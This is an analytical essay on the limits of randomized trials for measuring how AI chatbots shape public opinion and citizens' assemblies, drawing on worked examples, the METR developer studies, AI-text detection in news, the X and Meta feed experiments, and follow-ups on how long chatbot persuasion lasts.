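### A small dose after a large one

Exposure to AI before the trial does not narrow the difference in exposure between the arms, since it is the same in both on average. But the ten-minute AI conversation that the researchers add to one arm is small compared with this earlier exposure, and its effect may shrink as the earlier exposure grows.

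A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let d stand for a person's total exposure to AI on some issue, in arbitrary units, and suppose that the percentage chance that she supports a law is

support = 40 + 20(1 − e^−d)

Suppose support is 40 + 20(1 − e^−d) percent, where d is a person's exposure to AI. Support starts at 40%, climbs quickly at first, and then levels off just below 60%. If the conversation in the trial adds 0.1 units of exposure, a new user's support rises by 20(1 − e^−0.1), or 1.9 points. For a person already at d = 2, it rises by 20(e^−2 − e^−2.1), or 0.26 points, although AI has already raised her support by 20(1 − e^−2), or 17.3 points.

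The table adds other levels of exposure. Its last column shows the result the trial would produce if the control arm used AI at home during the trial and so received half the dose (0.05 units).

| Exposure before the trial (d) | Points by which AI had already raised support | Trial result if the control arm uses no AI | Trial result if the control arm gets half the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.93 |
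| 1 | 12.6 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Substitution roughly halves the result in every row. Earlier exposure reduces it far more, especially among the people AI has influenced most. The effect is also much harder to detect in those people. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 10,500 people in each arm for a 1.9-point difference and about 580,000 for a 0.26-point difference.

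A real sample would include participants from different rows. If half were new users and half were at d = 2, the measured average effect would be about 1.1 points, with nearly 90% of it coming from the new users. AI would already have raised average support by about 8.6 points, all of it among the experienced users.

The curve is an assumption, because nobody has measured how opinion responds to total exposure to AI, or how many ten-minute conversations would equal two years of ordinary use. The trial's result of 0.26 points for an extra 0.1 units would also fit other shapes. If the curve were a straight line, an extra 0.1 units would have the same effect on everyone, and a researcher could scale up that result to estimate that the first two units had moved support by about 5 points. That is still twenty times the measured effect, but well short of 17.3. If it started flat and steepened,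 because people come to trust a chatbot only after long use, the earlier shift would be smaller than 5 points.

Xu and colleagues' search experiment provides a little evidence on how AI's influence changes with repeated exposure, and it is mixed. The benefits summary changed attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic, as one would expect if the first exposure has most of the effect, but the harms summary showed no such pattern. The benefits summary also had more effect on people who trusted AI more, which would suggest the opposite if regular use builds trust. The researchers did not randomly assign familiarity or trust, and they asked about familiarity after participants had seen the page, so neither result is much evidence about the effects of years of use.

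### Who agrees to go without AI

The random draw assigns people to the control arm only after they have agreed to join a study in which they might go without AI, and regular AI users may refuse.

This has already happened in research on software development. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran an experiment in which experienced programmers submitted their own upcoming tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. AI made the tasks take 19% longer. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) reports that the no-AI condition had become a serious obstacle. More developers now declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One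 developer finished none of their no-AI tasks.

In the second experiment, AI now appeared to speed up developers returning from the first study by 18% and new recruits by 4%, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI were missing. It also thinks that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour drove some people away.

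Public-input processes should have a milder version of this problem. A few hours of discussion without a chatbot is a much smaller sacrifice than doing half of one's paid work unaided, and about half of American adults do not use chatbots. Where refusals occur, their effect depends on when they happen. If heavy users turn down the study before random assignment, the two arms remain comparable with each other but no longer represent the public. In the example with the curve, a sample made up only of new users would show 40% support in the control arm, when support in the half-and-half population is 48.6%. The trial would find an effect of 1.9 points instead of 1.1 because the people AI had influenced most had stayed away. If heavy users instead drop out after learning that they are in the control arm, the two arms are no longer comparable, and part of the gap between them comes from who left.

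METR's possible remedies include shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that the participant does not choose. Most public-input experiments already have short sessions and a fixed topic. METR also considered assigning each developer to work always with AI or always without it, the usual design in public-input experiments, but expected this to make the refusals worse.

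### Answers that AI writes

Some people who take surveys for pay may paste the questions into a chatbot and submit its answers as their own. Assigning them to the control arm does not prevent this.

Suppose that a fifth of the respondents in both arms have a chatbot answer for them, and that the chatbot supports the proposed law 90% of the time. Among people who answer for themselves, support is 50% in the control arm and 54% in the treatment arm. The control arm will record 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58% support, and the treatment arm 61.2%. The measured effect falls from 4 points to 3.2, which is a tolerable error. But the organiser believes that 58% of people without the tool support the law, when only 50% of those who answered for themselves do. Comparing the arms doesn't reveal this error, because the chatbot's answers raised support in both by about the same amount.

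Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, address a related problem on online platforms, where an experimenter doesn't know which accounts are human and which are AI agents. Their method requires an estimate of the probability that each account is human, for example from a classifier. It compares groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans and in how much treatment they received, then extrapolates to what would happen among humans alone. They report that on a simulated platform, where language models played both the humans and the AI agents, standard estimators missed the effect on humans entirely and theirs recovered it accurately.

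The method might help with surveys if someone can estimate accurately which respondents are using AI to answer. But it treats each account as either human or AI, so it doesn't fit a respondent who writes half her answers herself and has a chatbot polish the rest. It would also recover only the treatment's effect on human respondents, who were exposed to AI before the experiment.

### Supervised sessions

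Researchers can prevent some of this by holding sessions in a room with a facilitator and asking people to put their phones away. Online, they can use attention checks, questions with one obviously correct answer that catch respondents who are not reading, but a capable chatbot would probably pass most of them. Supervision works better because it stops control participants from consulting AI during the session and stops anyone from submitting a chatbot's answers as their own. If the whole study fits into one supervised session, participants also cannot ask a chatbot about it at home partway through.

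In the table above, this would move a trial from the last column to the one before it. For people at d = 2, the result would improve from 0.13 points to 0.26, but AI would still have moved both arms by 17.3 points before participants arrived.

To reach that part, the organiser would have to keep people away from AI for much longer, for example by paying them to avoid it for three months before the process. She would then face METR's problem in full, because the people who rely on AI most would be the first to decline. Those who accepted would still read the news and talk to colleagues who used AI. The three months would also help only if AI's earlier influence on their opinions faded in that time.

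## Experts, journalists and organisers who inform both groups

Members of a citizens' assembly who do not use a chatbot still read the briefing paper, listen to invited experts, read the news and vote on proposals that a facilitator helped to word. Members who have the AI tool do the same, usually with the same briefing and experts. The briefing paper, experts, facilitators and news outlets are shared sources, meaning people, organisations or documents that inform both arms of the experiment. If AI changes a shared source, it can shift answers in both arms without creating a difference between them.

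### From the question to the final wording

Organisers can steer a public-input process without AI. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) examines two citizens' panels, drawing on attendance at every session and interviews with organisers. The European Commission brought together 150 EU citizens over three weekends in 2023 to discuss virtual worlds, and the Belgian government brought together 60 Belgians in 2024 to discuss AI. The consultancy Missions Publiques helped run both. Petit and Oleart argue that the organisers' choices kept the results in line with existing EU policy, which they believe large technology companies had already shaped. They call this "citizenwashing". Most assemblies involve similar choices, and AI could influence every one of them.

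Organisers start by choosing the question. The Commission asked its panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, so participants discussed how to develop them, not whether to. An official who asks a chatbot for ten possible questions will probably pick one of the ten. Both groups then answer that question, so comparing them cannot show how people would have answered a different one.

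The Commission's information kit gave virtual clothes fittings for online shoppers as its first example of a benefit, ahead of medical and educational uses. The Belgian organisers handed out no briefing at the start but shared a list of books, films and television series. It included books by the president of Microsoft and by a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as well as the dystopian series *Black Mirror*.

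In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for the non-profit DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) suggest using AI to turn long information packs into podcasts, videos and images, because people with more time and education are more likely to read the text. They want human experts to stay involved in assembling the evidence and the first drafts. A person or an AI would still have to decide what to leave out when turning a 40-page pack into a ten-minute podcast, and members of both arms would hear the same podcast.

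Organisers also choose who testifies. On the virtual worlds panel, Commission staff gave the largest share of the expert input, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. The organisers played a promotional film by the carmaker Renault without a critical view alongside it. On the Belgian panel, the organisers changed the line-up of experts for the last session because they thought participants had been too critical of AI. An organiser who asks a chatbot to suggest speakers could tilt a line-up without meaning to. AI could also affect what the speakers talk about. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a proposal to let AI reduce members' questions to a number that experts can answer. If the AI drops an unusual objection, nobody in either arm of an experiment hears the experts' reply to it.

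Moderators decide which points a group pursues. At the Belgian panel, a moderator cut off a participant who pointed out that a discussion of AI in warfare had mentioned Ukraine repeatedly but not Israel's war in Gaza. Chwalisz and colleagues list tools that draft a facilitator's conversation guide or send private prompts to inexperienced facilitators. If facilitators in both arms use the same guide, neither arm is likely to discuss a topic the guide omits.

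After people deliberate, someone has to turn hours of talk into a few options to vote on. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received an AI-written summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. Without it, some members could hardly have followed the others. But a summary that merges two positions makes it harder to vote for either one separately. One facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that sorting ideas into themes is "the heart of the process", and others said participants lose energy when AI does it.

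Petit and Oleart have good evidence that organisers made important choices, but weaker evidence of how much those choices affected the results. More than a quarter of the virtual worlds panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation and the labour market. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. Petit and Oleart had no comparison panel with a different question or different experts, so they cannot show that citizens would otherwise have asked for stricter rules. They accept that agreement between citizens and existing policy is not a problem in itself, and that organisers have to narrow a topic.

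The Belgian organisers wanted to hear what citizens thought and felt about AI before anyone explained it to them, and they described the new line-up of experts as a way to restore balance. A trial that gave half of each panel a chatbot would not have settled the dispute over these choices, because both halves would have worked from the same question and heard the same speakers.

### How much of the material AI writes

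The most recent figure for news comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested several AI detectors on 1,000 American news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 188 of them (19%) as at least partly AI-written. Desai and colleagues collected the articles to see whether detectors still work on new text, so the 19% is not an estimate for American news as a whole.

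In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It classified 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-written. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Only 7 of the 200 flagged articles they checked by hand disclosed AI use, so participants could not reliably report how much AI-written news they read.

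Opinion pieces may matter more to a public-input process than weather reports, which had the highest scores. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces that summer, compared with 0.71% of other articles. Regular columnists hardly ever had a piece flagged. Rates were highest for guest writers who were politicians, executives and scientists, the sort of people organisers invite to testify. AI text can also reach readers through a reporter who does not use AI. Russell and colleagues found an AI-written quotation, probably supplied by the person the reporter had asked for comment, in an article that Pangram classified as human-written.

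Turkish figures are much lower. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that AI had rewritten or revised between 2.0% and 2.7% of articles at three Turkish outlets in January 2026. But the study used its own detector, and detectors differ in where they separate light editing from AI writing, so part of the gap between the two countries may come from the detectors.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) recommends treating a detector's result as a noisy measurement and describes a standard correction, which other researchers have applied to scientific preprints:

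true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged 5 of them, or 0.1%. Desai and colleagues found that a later version caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Correcting the 9.1% flagged share for both rates gives (9.1 − 0.1) / (97 − 0.1), or 9.3%, so these errors barely change the estimate. But if half of the articles involving AI had only a few reworked sentences, and the detector missed all of those, it would catch about 50% of the articles involving AI, and the true share would be 18%. The flagged share is better seen as a lower bound on the share of articles AI had some part in.

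Surveys of journalists find far more AI use than detectors do. Cision, a company that sells public-relations software, surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, and about a fifth said they did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). A 2024 survey found that 43% of British business journalists and 21% of British lifestyle journalists used AI professionally at least once a week (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, November 2025, *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms*).

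Surveys measure whether journalists use AI, while detectors look for AI-generated text. A journalist who uses AI to transcribe an interview will report using it, although her article may be the same as it would have been without it. Another asks a chatbot which angle to take and then writes every word himself, so a detector finds nothing. Cision's respondents may also differ from other journalists, because Cision, which recruited them, sells to the public-relations industry.

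Briefing writers rely more on scientific papers and official documents than on newspapers, but there is less evidence about AI text in those sources. Crotty and Kothari (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, report a growing share of detected AI text in open-access medical articles. Russell and colleagues cite earlier audits of peer reviews, academic papers and public communication. None of this work measures how much AI text appears in the ministry reports and consultation papers that a briefing is likely to draw on. Officials who look up background on the open web will find a lot of AI text, though. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites one estimate that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new English-language pages by mid-2025.

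### AI's words and AI's ideas

In August 2026 Pangram classified a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-written. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, argued that nobody could doubt the piece gave Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. If Gigot is right, readers still learned what Druckenmiller thinks, so the AI changed little that matters to a public-input process.

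Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (*IdeaLens*, 2026) built a detector to separate the question of who came up with a text's ideas from who wrote its words. They had AI models reduce a million web documents to outlines and paraphrase the outlines to remove the original wording. They trained IdeaLens to predict from an outline alone whether Pangram, an AI-text detector, had classified the full text as AI-written. Since the outlines kept little of the style, IdeaLens had to rely mostly on each document's claims and their order.

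When AI made minor corrections to human-written essays, Pangram flagged 54.6% of them and IdeaLens 0.5%. When AI wrote whole documents from a person's detailed outline, Pangram flagged 92.4% and IdeaLens 6.8%. A briefing paper can therefore get a high Pangram score even if an official planned every point and used AI only to write the sentences.

The opposite case, where an expert puts an AI's ideas in her own words, worries an organiser more, and ordinary detectors mostly miss it. Rajendhran and colleagues had people write 50 short stories in their own words from outlines of AI-written stories. Pangram flagged 8% of the results and IdeaLens 68%. Pangram would probably find nothing in the transcript of an expert who gets her main points from a chatbot and then speaks without notes. However, the experiment was small, and results for fiction may not apply to expert testimony.

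IdeaLens gave Druckenmiller's piece a 98.3% probability of containing AI ideas, above its threshold of 86.3%, though Rajendhran and colleagues stress that this is not direct evidence of how he wrote it. Even proof that AI suggested the ideas would not show that it changed the argument, because he might have made the same case without AI. Finding out whether AI changed what readers learned would require comparing the published piece with the one he would otherwise have written, which does not exist.

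### An assembly that met without AI

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days deliberating about AI without using it. EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. According to the organisers' report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026), they sent a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 replies. Of those who replied, 177 volunteered for all four days, and the organisers chose the 40 members from this group by a weighted random draw.

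Most members had probably used AI before they arrived, since 87% of the 734 respondents had used an AI tool in the past year. The assembly could not undo that, but it did prevent members from using AI during sessions, a problem that weakens many control arms. In the preamble to their proposals, members stressed that they had deliberated "as humans". If researchers had run a second assembly alongside it with AI tools, this one would have made a good control arm.

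Both assemblies would still have heard the same speakers. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and what Switzerland was doing with open models. Two members of the Swiss parliament then discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke on the second day. The EPFL AI Center does not report whether any of the speakers used AI to prepare or whether the organisers used it to plan the sessions, and banning AI from the room would not have affected either use.

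Salathé was also one of the organisers. Members gave EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and nothing here suggests that he tried to influence them. However, one of their 20 proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL listed among the example recipients. Members may well have wanted this before they came, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The organisers had no comparison group that heard other experts, so they cannot tell how much the talks influenced the proposal.

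On average, the 39 members who completed the exit survey also reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. Their assembly was the control arm and used no AI in its sessions. The talks, discussion with other members, or something in the two weeks between the first and second weekends may have caused the shift. If the parallel assembly with AI tools had shifted by the same amount, comparing the two would have shown no difference.

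### One briefing for both arms

Suppose a government runs a randomized experiment to ask the public about a proposed law that would let any customer speak to a human. An official interviews five experts and has AI draft a briefing from her notes, which both arms read. If she had drafted it herself, 50% of participants would have supported the law after reading it. The AI draft gives more space to customers' complaints and less to companies' costs, and 55% support the law. The treatment arm also gets a chatbot, which changes nobody's mind. Support is 55% in both arms, so the measured difference is zero even though the AI draft raised support by 5 percentage points.

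She can detect the effect of the draft by randomizing the briefing as well as the chatbot, which makes four groups.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-drafted briefing | 50% | 50% |
| AI-drafted briefing | 55% | 55% |

Comparing the columns shows that the chatbot has no effect. Comparing the rows recovers the 5 points that the AI draft added.

Comparing the four groups can also reveal effects that the official would misinterpret in a two-arm trial. Suppose some people in the treatment arm ask the chatbot what the AI-drafted briefing left out, learn about companies' costs, and change their minds, so support in the bottom right cell is 53%. If every participant had received the AI draft, the trial would have shown 55% support without the chatbot and 53% with it. The official would conclude that AI lowers support by 2 points, when the AI-drafted briefing had raised it by 5 and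 the chatbot had then lowered it by 2.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between briefings, the official would need about 1,560 readers for each. If participants discuss the law in groups of ten, she should randomize whole groups, and discussion will make the answers within each group somewhat alike. With a within-group correlation of 0.05, she would need about 2,260 people for each briefing. That is far more than any citizens' assembly has, so she would have to test the briefings in an online study first.

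An organiser would also need more than one draft of each kind, because two officials working from the same notes would write briefings that moved readers by different amounts. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 3 points for both human and AI drafts. With one draft of each kind, they alone would give the estimated gap between human and AI drafts a standard error of about 4.2 points, however many people read them. With ten of each, it would fall to 1.3 points. The officials would also have to write their drafts without AI. Rajendhran and colleagues had their 17 writers work in person to reduce the chance that they would use it, and an organiser could do the same with officials.

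Suppose that, over the past two years, the experts whom the official interviewed have read AI summaries of new research and tried out arguments on chatbots, and now favour the law more than they otherwise would. If they had formed their views in a world without AI, a human-drafted briefing based on their interviews would have produced 47% support instead of 50%. Both kinds of briefing draw on the same interviews, so the extra 3 points are in all four cells of the table. The baseline shift in this example is 8 points, but the experiment detects only the 5 that came from drafting.

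Randomizing the experts too would be of limited help. The official could base half the briefings on interviews with experts who avoid AI, but those experts probably differ from the others in age, field and opinions. They also read the same journals and talk to the same colleagues as their peers, so AI may have moved their views by part of the 3 points too. To estimate how far AI has moved a whole profession's views, researchers would need to compare places or periods in which its members had different exposure to AI.

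## Effects that build up over years or appear late

The experts in the customer-service example came to favour the law during two years of reading AI summaries and trying out arguments on chatbots. Most experiments on public input add about ten minutes of AI use, and even a long one adds only a few weeks. If AI changes opinions slowly, these experiments measure only the beginning of the change. Taking AI away from people who already use it may not undo its earlier effects. Some effects may appear only years after the exposure, when people who grew up with chatbots are old enough to join a citizens' assembly.

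### Six weeks of exposure and several years of it

Suppose each week of ordinary chatbot use raises a person's probability of supporting the law by 0.1 percentage points, and each gain fades with a half-life of one year. For simplicity, this example ignores diminishing returns, which would make later weeks add less.

Let r be the share of a gain that survives one week. For a half-life of one year, r is 2^(−1/52), or about 0.987. Someone who has used a chatbot for n weeks still has all of the latest week's 0.1 points, r times the previous week's, and so on back to the first week. Adding these up gives

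effect after n weeks = 0.1 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If each week adds 0.1 points and a share r of the accumulated effect lasts from one week to the next, the effect is 0.6 points after six weeks, 3.8 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It levels off at 0.1 / (1 − r), or about 7.6 points, where fading removes as much each week as the new week adds.

Suppose researchers recruit people who have never used a chatbot and randomly assign half of them to use one for six weeks. With 1,000 people in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, so if the effect were 0.6 points, the researchers would most likely report no significant effect. They would need about 116,000 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it, but only about 690 for the same chance of detecting the long-run effect of 7.6 points. The study has enough participants to detect the long-run effect, which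 is the one a developer cares about, but it is too short to produce that effect.

To get from 0.6 points to 7.6, the researchers would have to know the half-life, and a six-week result says very little about it.

| Half-life of each week's gain | Effect after six weeks | Effect after two years | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.4 points | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 13 weeks | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
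| 1 year | 0.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 5 years | 0.6 | 9.1 | 37.6 |

The six-week results in the table are all within 0.2 points of one another, but the long-run effects differ by a factor of 60. The long-run figure of 37.6 is not a realistic prediction, because the effect would take decades to build up and chatbots would run out of people to persuade. Still, two researchers could agree on a six-week result and disagree widely about the effects of years of use.

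### Taking AI away from people who already use it

Since people who have never used a chatbot are hard to find, researchers might instead recruit long-time users and pay half of them to stop. In the half-life example, a user who had reached 7.6 points would drop to 7.0 after six weeks without a chatbot, so the measured difference would again be 0.6. Starting and quitting produce the same difference only because the formula makes every gain fade at the same steady rate, and real opinions may not behave that way.

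Felton makes this point about social media with two more imaginary trials. In one, researchers recruit teenagers who have never used social media and assign half of them to join. In the other, they recruit teenagers who have used it daily for two years and assign half of them to quit. Suppose that during those two years, one of the daily users got into the habit of comparing herself with others online. Three weeks off social media may do little to break the habit, though three weeks of heavy use might be enough to start it in a newcomer.

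He describes the difference in terms of treatment histories, which record when a person was and wasn't exposed. Someone who wants to know what social media did to a 16-year-old would compare 14 years without it followed by two years with it to 16 years without it. In the usual trial, everyone has already had the same 14 years without it and two years with it, and only the next three weeks differ. An experiment that gives half of a group of chatbot users ten more minutes with a chatbot has the same structure.

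Hysteresis occurs when an effect persists after its cause is removed. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, illustrate it with the language-learning app Duolingo. If researchers asked a random half of its long-time users to stop for a week, those users would speak the language about as well as before. This would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Experiments that withdraw a technology will understate its effect when people learn from it faster than they forget.

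An effect can outlast its cause because people forget slowly, as in this example, or because the effect keeps itself going. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the second case to a match on dry tinder, where removing the match does not put out the fire. Suppose a chatbot recommends a newsletter that argues for the customer-service law, and the user subscribes and keeps reading it after she gives up the chatbot. A trial that took the chatbot away from her would find no effect, however long the trial ran.

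Withdrawal can also produce effects of its own. Long-time smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look like a safe way to stay slim and calm. Similarly, people who rely on a chatbot at work and go without it for two weeks may value it more at the end than at the start. If the survey then asks them how much access companies should have to AI, their answers will partly reflect the difficulty of going without it.

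These possibilities also limit what an organiser can achieve by paying participants to avoid AI for three months before an assembly. The break would remove about 1.2 of the 7.6 points in the half-life example and nothing in the newsletter subscriber's case.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best direct evidence that joining and quitting can have different effects comes from the social network X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between two feeds. The default "For you" feed uses an algorithm to select and order posts, including posts from accounts the user does not follow. The "Following" feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test switching in both directions in a single experiment, without X's cooperation.

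The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% had the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey fall into two experiments. Comparing the assigned feeds measures the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

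| Outcome (change in percentage points) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (p = 0.40) |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (p = 0.45) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (p = 0.61) |

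Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the policy and current-events questions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of those questions, even though that comparison had three times as many participants. Neither change affected which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other.

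Gauthier and colleagues traced part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Users whose algorithm was switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which show only posts from followed accounts, would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Long-time users of the algorithm kept the accounts they followed when it was switched off, so switching to the chronological feed did not undo the algorithm's effect on what they saw.

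A trial that only switched the algorithm off would therefore have correctly found that switching it off had no political effect on current users, but it would have missed the algorithm's earlier influence on them.

No participant went through both switching on and switching off the algorithmic feed, so the researchers inferred persistence by comparing different people. Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), goes further and reports that the effects persist after users return to the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others and used X more often. Reweighting the sample for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have led people both to pick the chronological feed and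 to react more strongly to the algorithmic one. The estimated effects of switching on are also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the effect of switching off differed from an exact reversal of switching on by more than chance would explain for policy priorities and views of Zelensky, but not quite for views of the Trump investigations.

Seven weeks is also a short time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the journalism professor Ramón Salaverría says the study cannot determine the effects of years of exposure, and the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán says nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades. The experiment supports hysteresis on one platform in one summer. It does not show that AI chatbots work the same way, although users can pick up sources and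 habits from a chatbot much as X users picked up accounts to follow.

### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

The X experiment was partly an attempt to explain earlier findings on Facebook and Instagram. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes how Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker to study the platforms' role in the 2020 American election. One experiment moved consenting users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

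Other experiments in the project showed people fewer reshared posts or less content from like-minded sources, and the measured effects on attitudes were small or absent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to using such results to "rule out" moderate or large effects of the platforms on society. By 2020 participants had used the platforms for years, and each experiment took away something they were used to. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect estimates to be pushed towards zero by hysteresis, in which effects persist after their cause is removed, and by the influence of friends who kept the normal feed, though they accept that overestimates are possible.

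Gauthier and colleagues regard the null result of the Meta feed study as consistent with their own, since both found no effect when the algorithm was switched off. But the Meta experiment did not test switching the algorithm on for new users, so it cannot confirm that doing so would have changed their views. The algorithm may simply have had less political influence on Facebook in 2020 than on X in 2023. Withdrawal sometimes does have an effect. In 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the result missed the researchers' preregistered threshold for significance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deactivation has effects because it cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which a chronological feed still shows.

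The feed study was also criticized later over what its control group had seen. Around the 2020 election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that these changes reduced the misinformation in the feed and that the feed study did not account for them. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, the public does not know the exact effects and timing of most of the 63 changes.

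The criticism matters because the study compared the chronological feed with whatever the algorithm was showing at the time. Suppose misinformation makes up 5% of posts in the chronological feed, 6% in the usual algorithmic feed, and 4% in the algorithmic feed under the emergency measures. Researchers who ran their experiment during the emergency would report that the algorithm reduces misinformation, although the algorithm increases it in ordinary months.

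The researchers replied in their own letter, and *Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial on the dispute. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the journal's editor-in-chief that Facebook had publicly announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta told the editor that it had been open about them. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, notes that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors but had no right to approve the results before publication.

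The emergency measures and hysteresis are separate problems. Even if Meta had left its algorithm alone, the study would have measured only the effect of switching it off. A study that switched an algorithm on would still have had trouble if the company changed the algorithm halfway through. Researchers who study AI routinely face such mid-study changes, because developers update their models every few months and control participants use those models at home.

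### How long a chatbot's influence lasts

If a chatbot's persuasion wears off within days, years of use may have little lasting effect, and a short trial will not miss much. Several experiments have now surveyed people again long enough after a conversation to test whether it does.

In late summer 2024, researchers had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. Slightly more remained in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025),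 which found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on British participants' political opinions was still present after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a person who tried to change their mind. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026, typically ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered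 this follow-up, but they found no sign that dropout explained AI's advantage. In a separate experiment on charity donations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

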